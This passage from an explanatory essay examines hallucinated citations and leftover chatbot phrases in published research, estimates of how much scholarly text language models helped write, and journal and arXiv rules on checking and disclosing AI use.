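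| Papers examined | Period | Share with at least one invented or invalid reference |
|---|---|---|
| Open-access biomedical papers (Topaz and colleagues) | 2023 | 0.04% |
| Open-access biomedical papers (Topaz and colleagues) | 2025 | 0.22% |
| Open-access biomedical papers (Topaz and colleagues) | First seven weeks of 2026 | 0.36% |
| Three language-processing conferences (Sakai and colleagues) | 2024 | About 0.3% |
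| Three language-processing conferences (Sakai and colleagues) | 2025 | 2.6% |
| Five large publishers (Nature and Grounded AI) | 2025 | About 1.6% |

The audits' rates for 2025 differ by a factor of twelve, and much of that difference may come from their methods. The rise within each audit is more reliable than any comparison between audits.

Peer review often fails to stop these references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analysed 100 fabricated citations in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that 29% had real identifiers that belonged to other work. It points out that reviewers do not check citations systematically. A reviewer who judges only whether a reference sounds right can miss a fabrication, much as the students failed to notice a fabricated theory. Editors can be just as careless. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good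 review’* describes an editorial co-written by editors of a higher education journal, in which at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors.

The supposed author of a cited work is sometimes the person best able to recognise the error. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill report that Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

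Readers can seldom tell how an invented reference entered a paper. An author could have copied it from a chat window, accepted it as a patch or received it from a co-author. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* adds that some of the Lancet cases may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers, or from deliberate manipulation. An invented reference also doesn't show whether the authors examined the rest of the text. They may have checked every suggested change of wording but trusted the bibliography.

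### Chat phrases left in articles

Leftover chatbot remarks are better evidence of how errors get from AI output into published papers. In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) analysed 500 examples of suspected undeclared AI use, which he had recognised mainly by such wording. These cases seem to occur in journals with higher citation counts and higher publication fees, which ought to be able to afford careful editing. Because Glynn collected only suspected cases, his data can't show what share of papers contain undeclared AI use, but he believes the examples cover only a small fraction of it.

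arXiv's examples of such remarks, as Research Information reports them, include a summary that ends "would you like me to make any changes?" A chatbot addresses that question to its user. If it appears in an article, somebody almost certainly copied a whole reply out of a chat, either in a separate window or in a panel beside the manuscript, and nobody read the result carefully.

A patch that contains only the revised sentence would leave no chatbot remark in the paper, even if the author accepted it unread. Suppose 1,000 authors paste chat replies into their papers unread, and 2% of them leave a remark behind. That gives 20 articles with leftover remarks. If 800 of these authors switch to patches but still accept text unread, only four such articles will appear. A decline in leftover remarks would therefore be poor evidence that authors had become more careful.

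Placeholders would be a fairer measure than conversational remarks. CERN Courier (2026) mentions papers in which the model had left an instruction to fill in the real numbers. A model can write such an instruction inside the text or table, so a patch could insert it as easily as copying and pasting could. Counting placeholders and conversational remarks separately would show whether only the remarks were disappearing, though researchers would still have to allow for newer models that leave fewer placeholders.

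### Estimates of AI-edited text

Several research groups have estimated how many papers were written with help from language models. Most look for words that suddenly became common after chatbots appeared, such as "delve", and calculate how much AI-assisted text would explain the increase. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* uses this method on PubMed abstracts, and *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compares earlier results of this kind. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) and *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) use newer methods and report higher figures.

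| Estimate | Papers | Share with signs of AI help |
|---|---|---|
| *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* | All fields, 2024 | Around 10% |
| *Delving into LLM-assisted writing* | PubMed abstracts, 2024 | At least 13.5% |
| *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | 31% |
| *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* | Full biomedical papers, 2024 | 52% |
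| *More than half of recent astronomy papers* | Astronomy papers, 2024 | 20% |
| *More than half of recent astronomy papers* | Astronomy papers, 2025 | 54% |
| *More than half of recent astronomy papers* | Astronomy papers, first half of 2026 | 87% |

The estimates for 2024 range from 10% to 52%, so they depend heavily on the method. Even within one study, the astronomy figure for 2025 has a statistical margin of 8 points either way, and a different assumption about the background could raise it by another 26 points.

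These numbers measure AI use, not whether authors examined the edits. The astronomy study counts a paper even if its author only ran one section through a model to correct the grammar, and it doesn't distinguish an author who weighed every suggestion and rejected half from one who accepted everything. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) helps explain why careful use would still leave marks on the text. In its experiments, polishing made vocabulary more sophisticated and sentence structure simpler across different models and prompts. It measured style, not meaning, so it doesn't show whether the edits were sound.

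If half of the biomedical papers from early 2026 had AI help, and all the fabricated references came from that half, about one assisted paper in 140 would contain a reference that the Lancet audit could catch. This doesn't mean that authors checked the edits in the other 139. Most wording changes involve no reference, so the audit would not detect a problem with a word such as "reduced".

### Rules on responsibility and disclosure

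arXiv has taken the firmest line. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors would face a one-year ban if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. Afterwards they could post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue had already accepted. The statement, which FlowingData (2026) reproduces, makes each author fully responsible for everything in the paper, however they produced it.

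The Next Web explains that authors may still use models for drafting and editing. Analytics Insight reports that the penalty is not automatic, since moderators have to act first. The evidence that counts is the invented references, leftover remarks and placeholders described above. Research integrity experts told Times Higher Education, in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), that they welcomed the rule but that arXiv might find it impossible to police at scale.

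Journals rely more on disclosure. Glynn described a consensus among publishers in 2024 that authors must declare generative AI used in writing. August and colleagues, who discuss only copy-editing, also advise authors to disclose it and to check the journal's guidelines. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) reports that such rules have not held back AI use. The study also searched 164,000 full papers for declarations.

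A declaration does not establish that the author examined the edits. *Work Engagement, Burnout, and Self-Care Index Scores*, a study of nurses in Greece, has an unusually full declaration. Its authors state that they used ChatGPT and Grammarly for language editing, critically reviewed all the suggested revisions, and kept no complete log of the models they used. The review may well have been thorough, but their statement is the only evidence a reader has. Enforcing rules that distinguish between kinds of AI use is harder still. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) argues that conferences cannot currently enforce rules that let reviewers use a model only for polishing.

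*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* proposes that conferences check references directly. Organisers would confirm that each cited work exists, that its authors, title and venue match, and that its identifier leads to it. They would pass anything suspicious to a person. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* goes further, arguing that invented citations could count as misconduct where citations function as data, as they presumably do in a review that counts published studies.

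Under these rules, arXiv can't detect uncritical acceptance directly, because it sees only the text and has to infer from it what the author did. It may ban an author for not checking who examined all 500 patches but missed one false reference, and it would see no violation if another author applied all 500 unread and none contained an invented reference.

Defenders of such a rule can reply that it can deter carelessness without catching most cases. In the checking-cost model, a ban increases the author's loss from a missed flaw. Suppose a ban would set her back 200 hours of work, and arXiv catches one invented reference in 50. She would then lose an extra four hours, on average, for each one she misses. If 1% of the references a model suggests are invented, the ban makes it worth spending up to 2.4 minutes looking up each suggested reference, which is about how long it takes. Her co-authors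 have the same reason to check, since each author is responsible for the whole paper.

The reply works for references because arXiv has some chance of catching bad ones. It has almost no chance of catching "reduced", which any researcher might have written unaided, so the threat of a ban gives the author no extra reason to check that word. She could satisfy the rule by running her bibliography through a reference checker, and still accept every change of wording unread.
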